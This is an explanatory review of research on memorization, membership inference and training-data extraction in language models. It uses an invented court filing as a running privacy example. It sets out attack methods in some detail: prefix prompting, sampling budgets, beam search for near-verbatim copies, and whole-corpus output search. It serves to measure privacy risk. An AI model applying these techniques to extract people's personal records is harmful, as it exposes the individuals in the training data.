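# Extractability of documents seen only once during model training

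## What memorization, extraction and membership inference are

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this by training on a very large collection of documents, and it can later reproduce parts of them. It most readily reproduces text that appears many times in the collection. For a person whose name appears in a single sensitive record, the question that matters is whether the model can also reproduce a document that appeared only once.

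### From a document to a set of weights

The small pieces are tokens: common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. After "The dog barked at the", to borrow an example from Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

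p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To generate text, software picks a token, appends it to the prompt and repeats. If it always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same prompt in principle gives the same output. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the output can differ between runs.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text's tokens. With natural logarithms, a model that gives each of those tokens a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives each a probability of one fifth has a loss of 1.61.

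In a training step, software takes a batch of texts from the corpus, runs the model over them and computes the loss. It then works out, for each of the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its predictions), whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced that loss, and moves every weight a little in that direction before taking the next batch. The model keeps no separate copy of a text, only a small change to the weights, mixed in with the changes from every other text. Even so, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the optimal solution to the training task is to memorize which token follows every prefix in the training set. Large models fall well short of that optimum because the corpus is so big.

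An epoch is one full pass over a data set. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses an enormous general corpus, much of it from the web, and commonly lasts a single epoch in large training runs. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen data set, such as sample answers to users' questions or a company's own records.

### One filing, three kinds of disclosure

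Suppose a county court posts a filing of about 1,000 tokens, roughly two pages, on its website. In it, Ruth Averill of 41 Coldwater Lane states that her employer dismissed her after she had an epileptic seizure at work. (The filing and the people in it are invented.) A crawler collects the page, and it enters a pretraining corpus as a singleton document, meaning the corpus contains one copy of it and no near-duplicate (a version that differs only in spacing, formatting or a few words). Real postings often appear in a corpus several times, but in this example the filing appears only once.

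The filing could now come to light in three ways, each of which can happen without the others. The model could reproduce the filing's wording. The model could state a fact from the filing, such as Averill's epilepsy, without using the filing's wording. Or someone could work out that the filing was in the training data, which is membership inference.

The model might continue the filing's fourth paragraph, about the factory floor and the ambulance, word for word without giving a name or address. Something close to this happened when Carlini and colleagues attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They recovered source code verbatim but were almost never able to recover the authorship notice, which often stood before the code or in a separate file. Similarly, a passage about an unnamed woman's seizure would reproduce the filing's wording without the fact that would hurt Averill most. A reader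 without a copy of the filing might not realise where the passage came from, because it would read like any fluent account of an accident.

A model can disclose a fact from a document without reproducing its wording. For example, a user might ask why Ruth Averill left her job, and the model might answer that she has epilepsy, in a sentence found nowhere in the filing. Lemley and Cooper describe a rough parallel. They prompted Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta released for download, with the first few sentences of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was in Llama's training data. The model did not reproduce the book, but its output named James Stark and Sandman Slim, neither of whom the prompt had mentioned. The model may have learned the names elsewhere, since a published novel's characters also appear in reviews and on fan pages. Similarly, an outsider could not tell whether the answer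 about Averill came from the filing, a newspaper report or a lucky guess, so a disclosed fact does not by itself establish membership.

There is better evidence that a text's membership in the training data can be detected even when the text itself is impractical to extract. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, pretrained a model of 140 million parameters for one epoch on about 7 million web texts. Their attack compared the model's loss on a text with the losses of 128 reference models trained for the purpose, some on that text and some not. Few attackers have such resources. Half of the candidate texts were members, meaning they were in the training data. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack flagged most strongly, 713 were members, where guessing would have found about 500. The researchers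 then checked whether prompting the model with the first 50 tokens of these members would produce the next 50. Even the easiest member to extract would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

Membership is often the mildest of the three disclosures for a general web corpus, because learning that a crawler once picked up a public court page reveals little about Averill. It reveals more when the people in the data set have something sensitive in common. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where knowing that someone's record was included discloses the diagnosis. Similarly, if a developer fine-tuned a model only on the case files of an epilepsy charity, knowing that Averill's file was among them would be enough to disclose the epilepsy.

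A model cannot memorize text it was not trained on, so proof that it has memorized the filing's wording is also proof that the filing, or a near-duplicate, was in the training data. But the filing can be in the training data without the model memorizing it.

### Memorization and extraction

A model has memorized a training text when it gives that text a higher probability than general predictability explains. Much of any court filing is predictable, so a model trained on other filings will complete the standard opening formula of a complaint whether or not it trained on Averill's. How much higher the probability must be to count as memorization depends on the threshold used.

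Extraction means getting a model to output memorized training text, exactly or nearly so. Testers usually split a passage in two, prompt the model with the first part (the prefix), and check whether the output contains the second (the suffix). Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, distinguish memorization, which happens during training and is a property of the model itself, from extraction, which a user does later with a prompt. They call near-exact output of training text "regurgitation", regardless of what the user intended.

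Researchers define memorization in different ways. Cooper and Grimmelmann require that someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of the text from the model, by any means. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao et al., 2025) lists several other definitions, including counterfactual memorization, which measures how much a model's predictions on a text change depending on whether the text was in training. The choice of definition may matter little for a bestselling novel, but it can determine whether a document seen only once counts as memorized. One pass over the document may measurably raise the probability the model assigns to it without allowing anyone to reconstruct any of it.

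A hypothetical example shows how wide that gap can be. Suppose a model that never trained on the filing would give each token in a 50-token passage from it a probability of one fifth, so the whole passage has a probability of about 10⁻³⁵. Suppose training on the filing raises each token's probability to one half. The passage's probability is then about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, some 10²⁰ times higher, which is memorization by any probability-based standard. But a user would have to submit the prompt more than 3 × 10¹⁵ times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the passage even once, which would take about 100,000 years at a thousand queries a second. The passage is easy to extract only when every token's probability is close to 1. At 0.99 per token, it appears in about 60 percent of attempts.

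Real models show the same gap. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*. As a baseline for what predictability alone would produce, they used a later book by the same novelist, published after the model's training data ended. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of the novel, but only 12.3 percent could be extracted verbatim, with near certainty, within 100,000 queries. This shows that a model can memorize text well above the level of chance without the text being practical to extract. It doesn't show how much of a singleton a model memorizes, because a famous novel is copied and quoted many times.

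A model may have memorized a text even if an attempt to extract it fails. The attempt can fail because the model gives the text a low probability or because the prompt is poor. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2, under greedy decoding, continued "3.14159" correctly for 25 digits of pi. When they changed the prompt to "pi is 3.14159", it gave 799 correct digits. They also found 273 memorized passages by prompting the model with snippets of web text. None of these passages came back reliably from the same snippet, but nearly all came back with high probability when the prompt included everything that had preceded the passage in the earlier output.

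In a deployed product, a filter can block an output that the underlying model would readily produce. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which holds complete scans but permanently withholds some snippets and pages from searchers. An attack can also succeed without anyone being able to confirm it. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* verifiably recovered only about 0.00001 percent of GPT-2's training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) attributes this low figure largely to the difficulty of checking outputs against a training set that the attackers did not have.

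A tester who tries fifty prompts on Averill's behalf and gets nothing has learned only that those fifty prompts fail. That is still useful, because if no feasible number of queries would bring out the passage, the practical risk to her from its wording is small, even if the model has memorized it. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that is both memorized and almost certain to appear within a realistic number of queries.

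### k-eidetic memorization

Carlini and colleagues introduced k-eidetic memorization, the standard measure of how rare a memorized text was in the training data. A string s is k-eidetic memorized if it can be extracted from the model and appears in at most k documents of the training set X, or |{x ∈ X : s ⊆ x}| ≤ k. They count s as extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation. Because finding the most likely long string is infeasible, they also accept a string that an ordinary decoding method produces from the prompt. The name comes from eidetic, or photographic, memory, the ability to recall something after seeing it once.

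Low values of k matter most for privacy. GPT-2 can recite the MIT software licence in full, but that licence occurs thousands of times in its training data, and repeating it harms nobody. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) gives the example of a person's name next to a phone number, which is likely to occur in only a few documents or in one. The fewer places a text appears, the more a model increases its exposure by repeating it. Carlini and colleagues extracted some content that was no longer on the web pages it came from. Similarly, if the court took Averill's filing down, a model that had memorized it would still contain it.

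The rule has exceptions. For example, a company may mention an unreleased product's name in hundreds of internal messages, which makes k large even though the name is still secret.

### One copy and one exposure

The number k counts the documents that contain a string, not the number of times the model trains on it. If Averill's name appears fifteen times in her filing and her address once, both have k = 1, but a single pass over the filing trains the model on her name fifteen times. Carlini and colleagues list nine random-looking strings that they extracted from GPT-2. Each came from only one training document but occurred between 10 and 311 times within it.

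Training for more than one epoch multiplies the count again. An exposure is one occasion on which training updates the model on a given text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for about 12 epochs, so a page with a single copy in the corpus had about 12 exposures, and the string that occurred ten times on its page was seen about 120 times. GPT-2 results with k = 1 therefore concern text from one document, not text the model saw only once.

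Hayes and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the effect of repeated exposure from that of duplicate copies in the data. They trained one small model for one epoch on a full data set, and another with the same design for two epochs on half of it, so that both processed the same number of tokens. They scored their membership attack by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.620 against the one-epoch model. Against the two-epoch model, it was 0.628 after the first epoch and 0.744 after the second. Halving the data made almost no difference by itself, and the increase came with the second pass, although no copies had been added.

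One copy of Averill's filing in the corpus and one epoch of pretraining make one exposure. If a developer later fine-tunes the model for three epochs on court documents that include the filing, the total rises to four.

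## How extraction is measured and when a match counts as memorization

Most extraction tests prompt the model with the opening of a training passage, so their results measure what someone who already has those words could extract. A match alone does not establish memorization, because a good model also completes some passages it never trained on.

### The standard test

Applied to Ruth Averill's filing, the standard test has four steps:

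1. Take 100 consecutive tokens from the filing and split them into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix.
2. Prompt the model with the prefix and nothing else.
3. Let the model generate 50 tokens by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token.
4. Compare the output with the suffix. If all 50 tokens match, the passage counts as extracted. If one differs, it does not.

Researchers call this discoverable extraction, and developers often report the resulting rate when they release a model. Lengths vary between studies, but *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes 50 tokens (about 37 words) as the shortest output that researchers tend to accept as evidence of memorization.

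The standard test takes little compute, but it checks only one output, so a single wrong token can change the result. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an openly released research model. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a training suffix. The model ranked the true 37th token second, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and the output never returned to the true suffix. Yet given the correct preceding text, the model ranked every later token of the true suffix first. With top-k sampling, which here drew each token at random from the model's 40 most probable (k = 40), the whole suffix had a 16.2 percent chance of appearing on each attempt. A user would therefore need about six tries on average to get a passage that the standard test records as not extracted.

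### Probabilistic extraction

Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the suffix's probability directly. This probability, p, is the product of the suffix's token probabilities, given the prefix. Computing p does not require generating any text. The tester feeds the model all 100 tokens at once and reads off the probability it gave to each actual token of the suffix. The chance that one sample misses the suffix is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the suffix at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and reaching a chance c takes

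n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

samples. The researchers checked the formula on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 outputs for each, and the observed frequencies matched it.

Suppose the model gives each of the 50 tokens in one of Averill's paragraphs a probability of 0.9. Then p = 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and a user needs about 580 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing the paragraph at least once. If each token has a probability of 0.8, the user needs about 210,000 samples.

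Greedy decoding would produce the same paragraph on the first attempt, since a token with a probability of 0.9 is always the most likely one. At 0.6 per token, p is only about 8 × 10⁻¹², too small for random sampling to work in practice, but greedy decoding would still produce the text. The Pythia passage is the reverse case, where sampling works and greedy decoding fails. A tester who wants to know what a determined user could extract should try both.

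Hayes and colleagues set no general limit on how many samples are too many, because a risk that is acceptable for a generic phrase may not be acceptable for personal information. They also point out that a secret extracted after several attempts can be as useful to an attacker as one extracted at once, if the attacker can check it independently. An attacker can check 580 candidate phone numbers by dialing them, but someone who extracts 580 versions of Averill's paragraph may have no way to tell which one is true, since the other 579 may read just as well.

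### Near-verbatim extraction

Requiring an exact match also misses outputs that any reader would call a copy. Given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 13B with greedy decoding reproduces the rest but ends with an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so the standard test counts the extraction as a failure.

Near-verbatim extraction allows for small differences by accepting any output within a set edit distance of the suffix. The usual measure is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. This is easy to apply with greedy decoding, which produces only one output to compare. Computing the total probability of all acceptable outputs is much harder. For a 50-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10¹² sequences differ from the original in at most two positions. Estimating the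 total by sampling can take around 100,000 samples for a single passage.

In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) introduced a way to estimate the probability of near-verbatim extraction with less computation. Their algorithm extends many partial continuations in parallel, keeps the 20 most probable at each step, and adds up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the suffix. The sum is a lower bound because the search discards some acceptable continuations, and it takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. For the *Gatsby* passage, the exact suffix has a probability of 0.143, but three close versions together have a probability of 0.358.

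The difference is large across a whole data set too. The researchers tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose developer has published its training data, on Wikipedia passages, counting a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.001. The rate was 1.42 percent for exact matches and 2.57 percent when they allowed near matches. In some cases a passage went from zero to above 0.85. (Zero is possible because top-k sampling never picks a token outside the k most probable.)

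For privacy, though, the harm from a near match depends on which tokens are wrong, so a tester interested in that harm would have to check them. A version of Averill's paragraph that differs only in punctuation discloses everything. If only her surname and house number were wrong, the output would disclose much less, even though it might be just four or five tokens away from the original, within the tolerance of five that researchers commonly use.

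### How the prompt and the passage change the result

A longer prefix usually makes the suffix more probable. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) measured this with 50,000 passages of web text and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the suffix at 32 tokens and used prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 tokens. In all three models, the suffixes became substantially more probable with each increase in prefix length.

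They also placed a related or unrelated document before the prefix, as happens when a chatbot retrieves documents to help answer a question. This lowered the overall extraction rate because more passages fell below the extraction threshold than rose above it. But many passages stayed above the threshold whatever came before the prefix, and some exceeded it only with an added document. Nearly all the passages that crossed the threshold in either direction had started close to it. The threshold was very lenient, a probability of about 10⁻⁷ for the whole suffix, so a passage that only just met it would need some 27 million samples to appear with 95 percent probability.

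The result also depends on which passage the tester chooses. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a test that gave a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B the first 25 tokens of training documents and checked whether it produced the next 25. The model completed many of them, especially software licences and other boilerplate. A court filing also opens with boilerplate, which consists of the name of the court, the parties, and a standard sentence or two. Testing only that opening would mostly show whether the model can reproduce court forms. It would show very little about whether the model memorized Averill's seizure, which comes in the fourth paragraph.

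Trying more prompts, like drawing more samples, can only raise the number of successes, and with enough prompts some successes will have nothing to do with memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the source of the *Da Vinci Code* figures in the previous section, gives a deliberately absurd example. The researchers asked a chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages word for word. It did so for 70.1 percent of 3,000 training passages and 70.6 percent of 3,000 passages from after the training cutoff.

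A published method has a subtler form of the same problem. It searches for a string of tokens that prompts the model to output a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the string is shorter. With a slightly relaxed success rule, Cooper and colleagues used this method to get Llama 2 13B to produce a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They then got it to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The string that produced Brunson's remark contained several of the remark's words.

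### The matched comparison

Cooper and colleagues conclude that an output can show memorization only if the tester also runs the same procedure on controls, which are similar passages from outside the training data, and compares the scores. They turn this comparison into a conformal test, a statistical test whose false-positive rate the tester chooses in advance. That rate is how often the test would declare a passage memorized when it was not in the training data.

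The tester picks N controls by the same rule as the candidates, so that they share the source, format and length. The score can be the probability p from above. The tester then chooses a target false-positive rate α, computes K = α(N + 1), rounded down, and sets the threshold at the K-th highest control score. A candidate counts as memorized only if it scores strictly above that threshold. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1 percent, K is 5, so a candidate must score above the fifth-highest control score.

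If the candidate is a non-member picked by the same rule as the controls, it is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places when all the scores are ranked together. Its chance of landing in the top K places is therefore K/(N + 1), or 5 in 5,001 here. Tied scores can only make the chance smaller. This holds however the scores are distributed, but only if the controls resemble the candidates. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidate's kind of text, the threshold will be too low and the test will produce too many false positives.

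The stated false-positive rate applies to each candidate separately, so someone who tests thousands of non-members should expect a few false positives. A candidate that falls below the threshold may still be memorized, since a different prompt might have extracted it.

The researchers applied the test to OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after its training cutoff. Each passage had a 50-token prefix, and the researchers tried suffixes of 10 and 50 tokens.

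| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Members reproduced exactly by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor, from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Threshold for p at a false-positive rate of about 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Members above that threshold, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

At 10 tokens, the floor, which is the match rate on controls the model never saw, is about 24 percent of the members' rate. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction is therefore no more than the model achieves on unseen text. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced 37 of the 5,000 members and one control. That control contained text from before the cutoff, so the 0.04 percent floor is too high.

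The 10-token test produces ten times as many exact matches as the 50-token test, but the lower half of the table shows that the 50-token test identifies more memorized passages. Many 10-token suffixes are easy to guess, so a member's suffix must be almost certain to appear before its score is evidence of memorization. Hardly any unseen 50-token suffix has a probability as high as 1 in 100,000, so a member with a probability of 1 in 10,000 already stands out. The usual cutoff of 1 in 1,000 for 50-token suffixes is therefore conservative, at least for this model and this kind of text.

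Clean controls are hard to find. Twelve of the 5,000 later passages contained older text that the model could have trained on, and most of these scored near the top. At the strictest false-positive rate available, where a member must score higher than every control, removing the twelve passages raised the measured memorization rate from 0.44 to 3.06 percent. This kind of contamination can only lower the measured rate.

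None of these figures measures how often text that occurs only once can be extracted, because other websites copy Wikipedia heavily. The next section covers that rate.

### A census of one document

The Wikipedia test estimates how common memorization is in a large population of passages. Averill would want to know how much of one particular filing the model has memorized. For a fixed document, Cooper and colleagues use a census, which scores the whole text instead of a sample:

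1. Slide a 100-token window along the document in small steps, and compute the probability of the second 50 tokens given the first 50 at every position.
2. Do the same for a matched control document that the model cannot have trained on.
3. Remove from the control any passages that quote older material.
4. Take the highest probability left in the control and round it up to the next power of ten. This is the threshold.
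5. Report coverage, the share of the document's characters that fall inside at least one suffix scoring above the threshold.

The researchers tried this on four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, each paired with a later book by the same author. The cleaning in step 3 proved necessary because the control for *The Hunger Games*, a later novel in the same series, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model reproduces well. Without the cleaning, Poe's lines would have set the threshold for everything else. Coverage ranged from most of *The Da Vinci Code* to practically none of Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, which had only one window that beat its control, although the book was in the training data.

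The census has no certified false-positive rate. Neighbouring windows share most of their text, so they are not independent samples, and the threshold is the highest score reached by a single control document.

Adapting the method to a court filing would take some care. If the window moves one token at a time, a filing of 1,000 tokens has 901 windows, far fewer than a novel. A single later filing of the same length would have equally few chances to produce a high score, and its maximum could be low by luck, so a tester would do better to pool many later filings from the same court. Stock clauses are a bigger problem. In the book experiments, the researchers removed reused text only from the control. If a tester did that here, the standard legal formulas in Averill's filing would easily clear the threshold, and the census would count them as memorized, even though the model had memorized them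 from thousands of other filings. To test whether the model memorized her filing in particular, the tester would have to remove those formulas from both her filing and the control, and look at the paragraphs that only she could have written.

### Memorized, but 10²¹ samples away

For the four books, the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, so a passage can count as memorized when its probability is barely above 10⁻²¹. Over 50 tokens, 10⁻²¹ corresponds to an average probability of about 0.38 per token. That is not quite double the one fifth assumed earlier for an unseen filing, but it makes the whole passage about 10¹⁴ times more probable. If no passage in a comparable unseen book scores nearly as high, predictability is a poor explanation for the score.

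But a user sampling at random would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95 percent chance of getting that passage, far more than the 100,000 queries that Cooper and colleagues treat as realistic.

Anyone with a downloaded model can also stay within that budget by using the beam search described above. On *The Da Vinci Code*, this search recovered passages covering 10.4 percent of the book word for word, including passages covering 1.8 percent of the book that random sampling would probably not have produced within 100,000 attempts. The search returned up to 800 continuations for each prompt, so an attacker without the book would still have had to pick out the right one, but the most probable continuation was correct for 6.1 percent of the text.

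### Can a model complete text it never trained on?

The matched comparison assumes that the tester can tell members from non-members. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) question how clear this distinction is. They pretrained models of 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the cases where it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed about 150,000 of these 50-token sequences. The researchers deleted every exact occurrence of those sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed up to 40 percent of them.

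Models can reproduce some passages that were deleted from their training data, so reproducing a passage seems weak proof that it was there. However, near-duplicates left in the data explain much of this result. The researchers took a random sample of the sequences that models could still reproduce after deletion, and they found near-duplicates of every one in the data. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target, models could still reproduce only about 1 percent of the sequences. Those were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had creatively composed the missing text.

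Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate of a training text is effectively a member. If one of many copies of a famous quotation is removed from the training data and the model still completes it, the model has memorized it from the other copies. The Roman numerals are not a problem either, because matched controls would contain similar patterns and score just as high, which would raise the threshold. On this reading, the experiment shows that deleting exact copies is a poor way to create non-members. That seems right, and Liu and colleagues' own account of the surviving sequences supports it.

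The reply is less complete against Liu and colleagues' other experiment. They took short texts too recent for the models to have seen, such as an excerpt from a news article, and made up to 2,000 distorted versions of each. In some versions they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, and in others they randomly switched letters between upper and lower case, which changes the tokens almost completely. They then fine-tuned models on the distorted versions alone. Even a model with 500 million parameters learned to reproduce one of the originals word for word from versions with half the tokens missing. A version with half its tokens replaced is far outside an edit distance of five, so the original was a non-member by the usual near-verbatim standard, but its score would beat any ordinary control's. The conformal test's guarantee doesn't cover such a case, because someone constructed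 the target's training data deliberately and did not pick the target by the same rule as the controls. Still, the training data contained all the information in the original text, in scrambled form.

Ordinary near-duplicates of Averill's filing are a more realistic concern than thousands of scrambled copies scattered across the web. If a model completes a distinctive 50-token passage about her seizure, and no passage in later filings scores nearly as high, then some version of that passage was almost certainly in its training data. The source could have been the court's page, a legal database's copy or a newspaper story that quoted the paragraph. It is impossible to tell which from the model's output, so anyone claiming that a model memorized a singleton also has to search the training data and show that there was no other copy.

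## What extraction studies find for text that occurs once

Researchers who study extraction from ordinary models usually take one that a developer has already trained, get it to output training text, and then search the corpus to count copies of that text. A count of one can mean that only one document contains the text, or that the text occurs at only one place in the corpus, but in either case the model may have trained on it more than once.

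### Strings from a single document in GPT-2

To attack GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each. For a third of the samples, they gave the model only a start-of-text marker. For another third, they also made the first 20 tokens more random, and for the rest they supplied a snippet of 5 to 10 tokens from the web. They then ranked the samples by six measures meant to detect memorized text. One measure compared how well GPT-2 predicted a sample with how much an ordinary file-compression program could shrink it, because text that the model predicts easily but that is hard to compress may be memorized. The researchers examined 1,800 highly ranked samples, which OpenAI checked against the training data, and found that 604 contained memorized text.

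Most of the extracted text was news, log files, licences, forum posts and similar material. But 16 samples contained contact details of private individuals, and one contained the usernames of six people in a chat-room conversation that appeared in exactly one training document.

Random strings are better evidence of memorization than prose, since a model cannot infer them from general knowledge. The attack recovered 21 number sequences that the researchers judged to have at least 50 bits of entropy, or more than 10¹⁵ equally likely possibilities. One was a 36-character identifier that OpenAI found in a single training document and that the model could not plausibly have produced by chance.

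However, a single document can repeat a string many times, as happened with the nine one-document strings described earlier. Even the least repeated, an 87-character string, had about 120 exposures.

The same study includes a small test of how often text had to be repeated before GPT-2 would reproduce it. One page in the training data listed links to Reddit posts, some of them many times. The researchers prompted the model with the opening shared by all the links and sampled 10,000 continuations. The largest GPT-2 produced every link that occurred 33 times or more. It did not produce the links that occurred 17 or 8 times, even when the researchers supplied the random code at the start of each link and searched more thoroughly. Over GPT-2's 12 or so epochs, 33 occurrences come to about 400 exposures and 17 to about 200. The threshold depends on the text and the prompt, because the model reproduced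 the 87-character string after about 120 exposures but not the links with about 200.

The study does not give an extraction rate for strings that appear in only one document. The researchers collected whatever text the model happened to produce, so they can say that it produced some of these strings, but not what share of all such strings it would produce.

### The copy-count curve begins at two

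Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured extraction rates by sampling passages from the training data and testing whether the model could complete them. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of openly released models trained on the Pile, a public corpus of 825 gigabytes. They grouped passages into narrow ranges by number of copies, from 2 to about 900, and took 1,000 passages from each range at each of ten lengths between 50 and 500 tokens. They then prompted the model with all but the last 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced those 50 tokens exactly.

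The share of extractable passages rose log-linearly with the number of copies, so each tenfold increase, such as from 10 to 100 or from 50 to 500, added about the same number of percentage points. The researchers concluded that text inserted once is rarely memorized.

That may well be true, but the curve does not measure it, because its lowest range is two copies. Extending the line to one copy is not safe either, because a straight line fitted to passages with dozens or hundreds of copies is weak evidence about text that occurs once. The counts also included only exact matches, so a passage with a count of two could have had many more near-duplicates.

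The study also tested 100,000 passages drawn at random from the Pile, regardless of how many copies each had. Given the first 950 tokens of a 1,000-token passage, the largest model (6 billion parameters) produced the last 50 tokens 7 percent of the time. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had trained on different data, did so 2 percent of the time. Passages with many copies are much rarer than passages with few, so most of the sample probably had few copies or only one. If so, the rate for passages that occur once cannot be much above 7 percent, even with such a long prompt. It could also be close to GPT-2 XL's 2 percent, because the sample does not separate these passages from those with hundreds of copies.

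Carlini and colleagues also looked at individual passages that were rare in the training data but that the largest GPT-Neo model still reproduced. They noticed that these passages tended to be easy to complete.

### A benchmark of strings that occur once

The LM Extraction Challenge, a public benchmark, appears to test singletons directly. It consists of 100-token strings from the Pile that each occur only once in the training data. An attacker receives the first 50 tokens and has to produce the other 50.

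In the December 2025 study cited earlier for its definition of low-k memorization, Al Sahili and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 1.3B on 1,000 of these targets. For each prefix, they sampled 20 candidate suffixes and submitted the one the model considered most probable. Across six sampling methods, the submitted suffix was exactly right for between 38.8 and 50.7 percent of the targets. They also tried using membership inference methods to choose among the candidates, but these improved little on picking the most probable one.

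A success rate near one half cannot be typical of text that occurs once. In the 2022 study, the rates on random passages from the Pile were 4 percent for the smallest GPT-Neo model and 7 percent for the largest, with 950 tokens of prompt instead of 50. Random passages should be easier to extract than text that occurs once, because some of them are duplicated. The benchmark's targets must therefore be unusually easy to extract, and its result doesn't measure how often an arbitrary singleton can be extracted.

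The count can also mislead because a 100-token string can occur once even if its second half occurs thousands of times. Suppose the prefix is the end of Ruth Averill's account of her dismissal and the suffix is the standard demand for a jury trial that follows it. The string counts as unique because no other document contains the two together, but a model can still complete it if it learned the suffix from other people's filings.

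Running the same 1,000 prefixes through a model that never trained on the Pile could show how much of the success is due to such cases. The 2022 study did this for its own passages, which had 2 to 900 copies. GPT-2 XL, which was not trained on the Pile, completed about 6 percent of them, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent. Al Sahili and colleagues report no such comparison for the once-only targets.

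### Searching every output against the whole corpus

Instead of fixing a target in advance, a researcher can let a model write and then search the entire training corpus for anything it copied. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, did this for three models whose training data are public:

- Comma, with 7 billion parameters, trained on openly licensed English text from a collection called Common Pile.
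- DFM Decoder, which is Comma after further training on a mixture of two-thirds Danish text (a corpus called Dynaword) and one-third Common Pile.
- OLMo 3 32B, trained on Dolma 3, a mostly web-crawled corpus of about 6 trillion tokens.

They built a searchable index of each corpus, and the index for Dolma 3 alone took up 52 terabytes. For every position in an output, their software finds the longest stretch of text starting there that appears word for word in the corpus. Any match is therefore in the training data, but the search cannot show whether the model learned the text from that data.

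The researchers compared five kinds of prompt, generating 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens with each. One consisted only of the marker that opens a document, and another added one common word, such as "The". Two used sentences that do not occur in the corpus, with everyday sentences in one and sentences close in subject to the training data in the other. The last used the first 50 tokens of randomly chosen training documents.

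The table shows how many outputs contained a training span of at least 50 tokens, excluding spans that just repeat one phrase. The "once only" columns count only spans whose first 50 tokens appear exactly once in the corpus.

| Model and corpus searched | No prompt: any span | No prompt: once only | Training prefix: any span | Training prefix: once only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7% | 6.6% | 13.6% | 5.1% |
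| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9% | 0.7% | 11.4% | 3.9% |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11.0% | 4.6% | 10.1% | 3.8% |
| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 41.4% | 0.4% | 9.0% | 0.4% |

About one in fifteen of Comma's unprompted outputs contained a long stretch of text with only one exact match in its training corpus. The rate was much lower when the prompts were ordinary sentences, at 0.3 percent for everyday sentences and 0.8 percent for sentences close to the training data.

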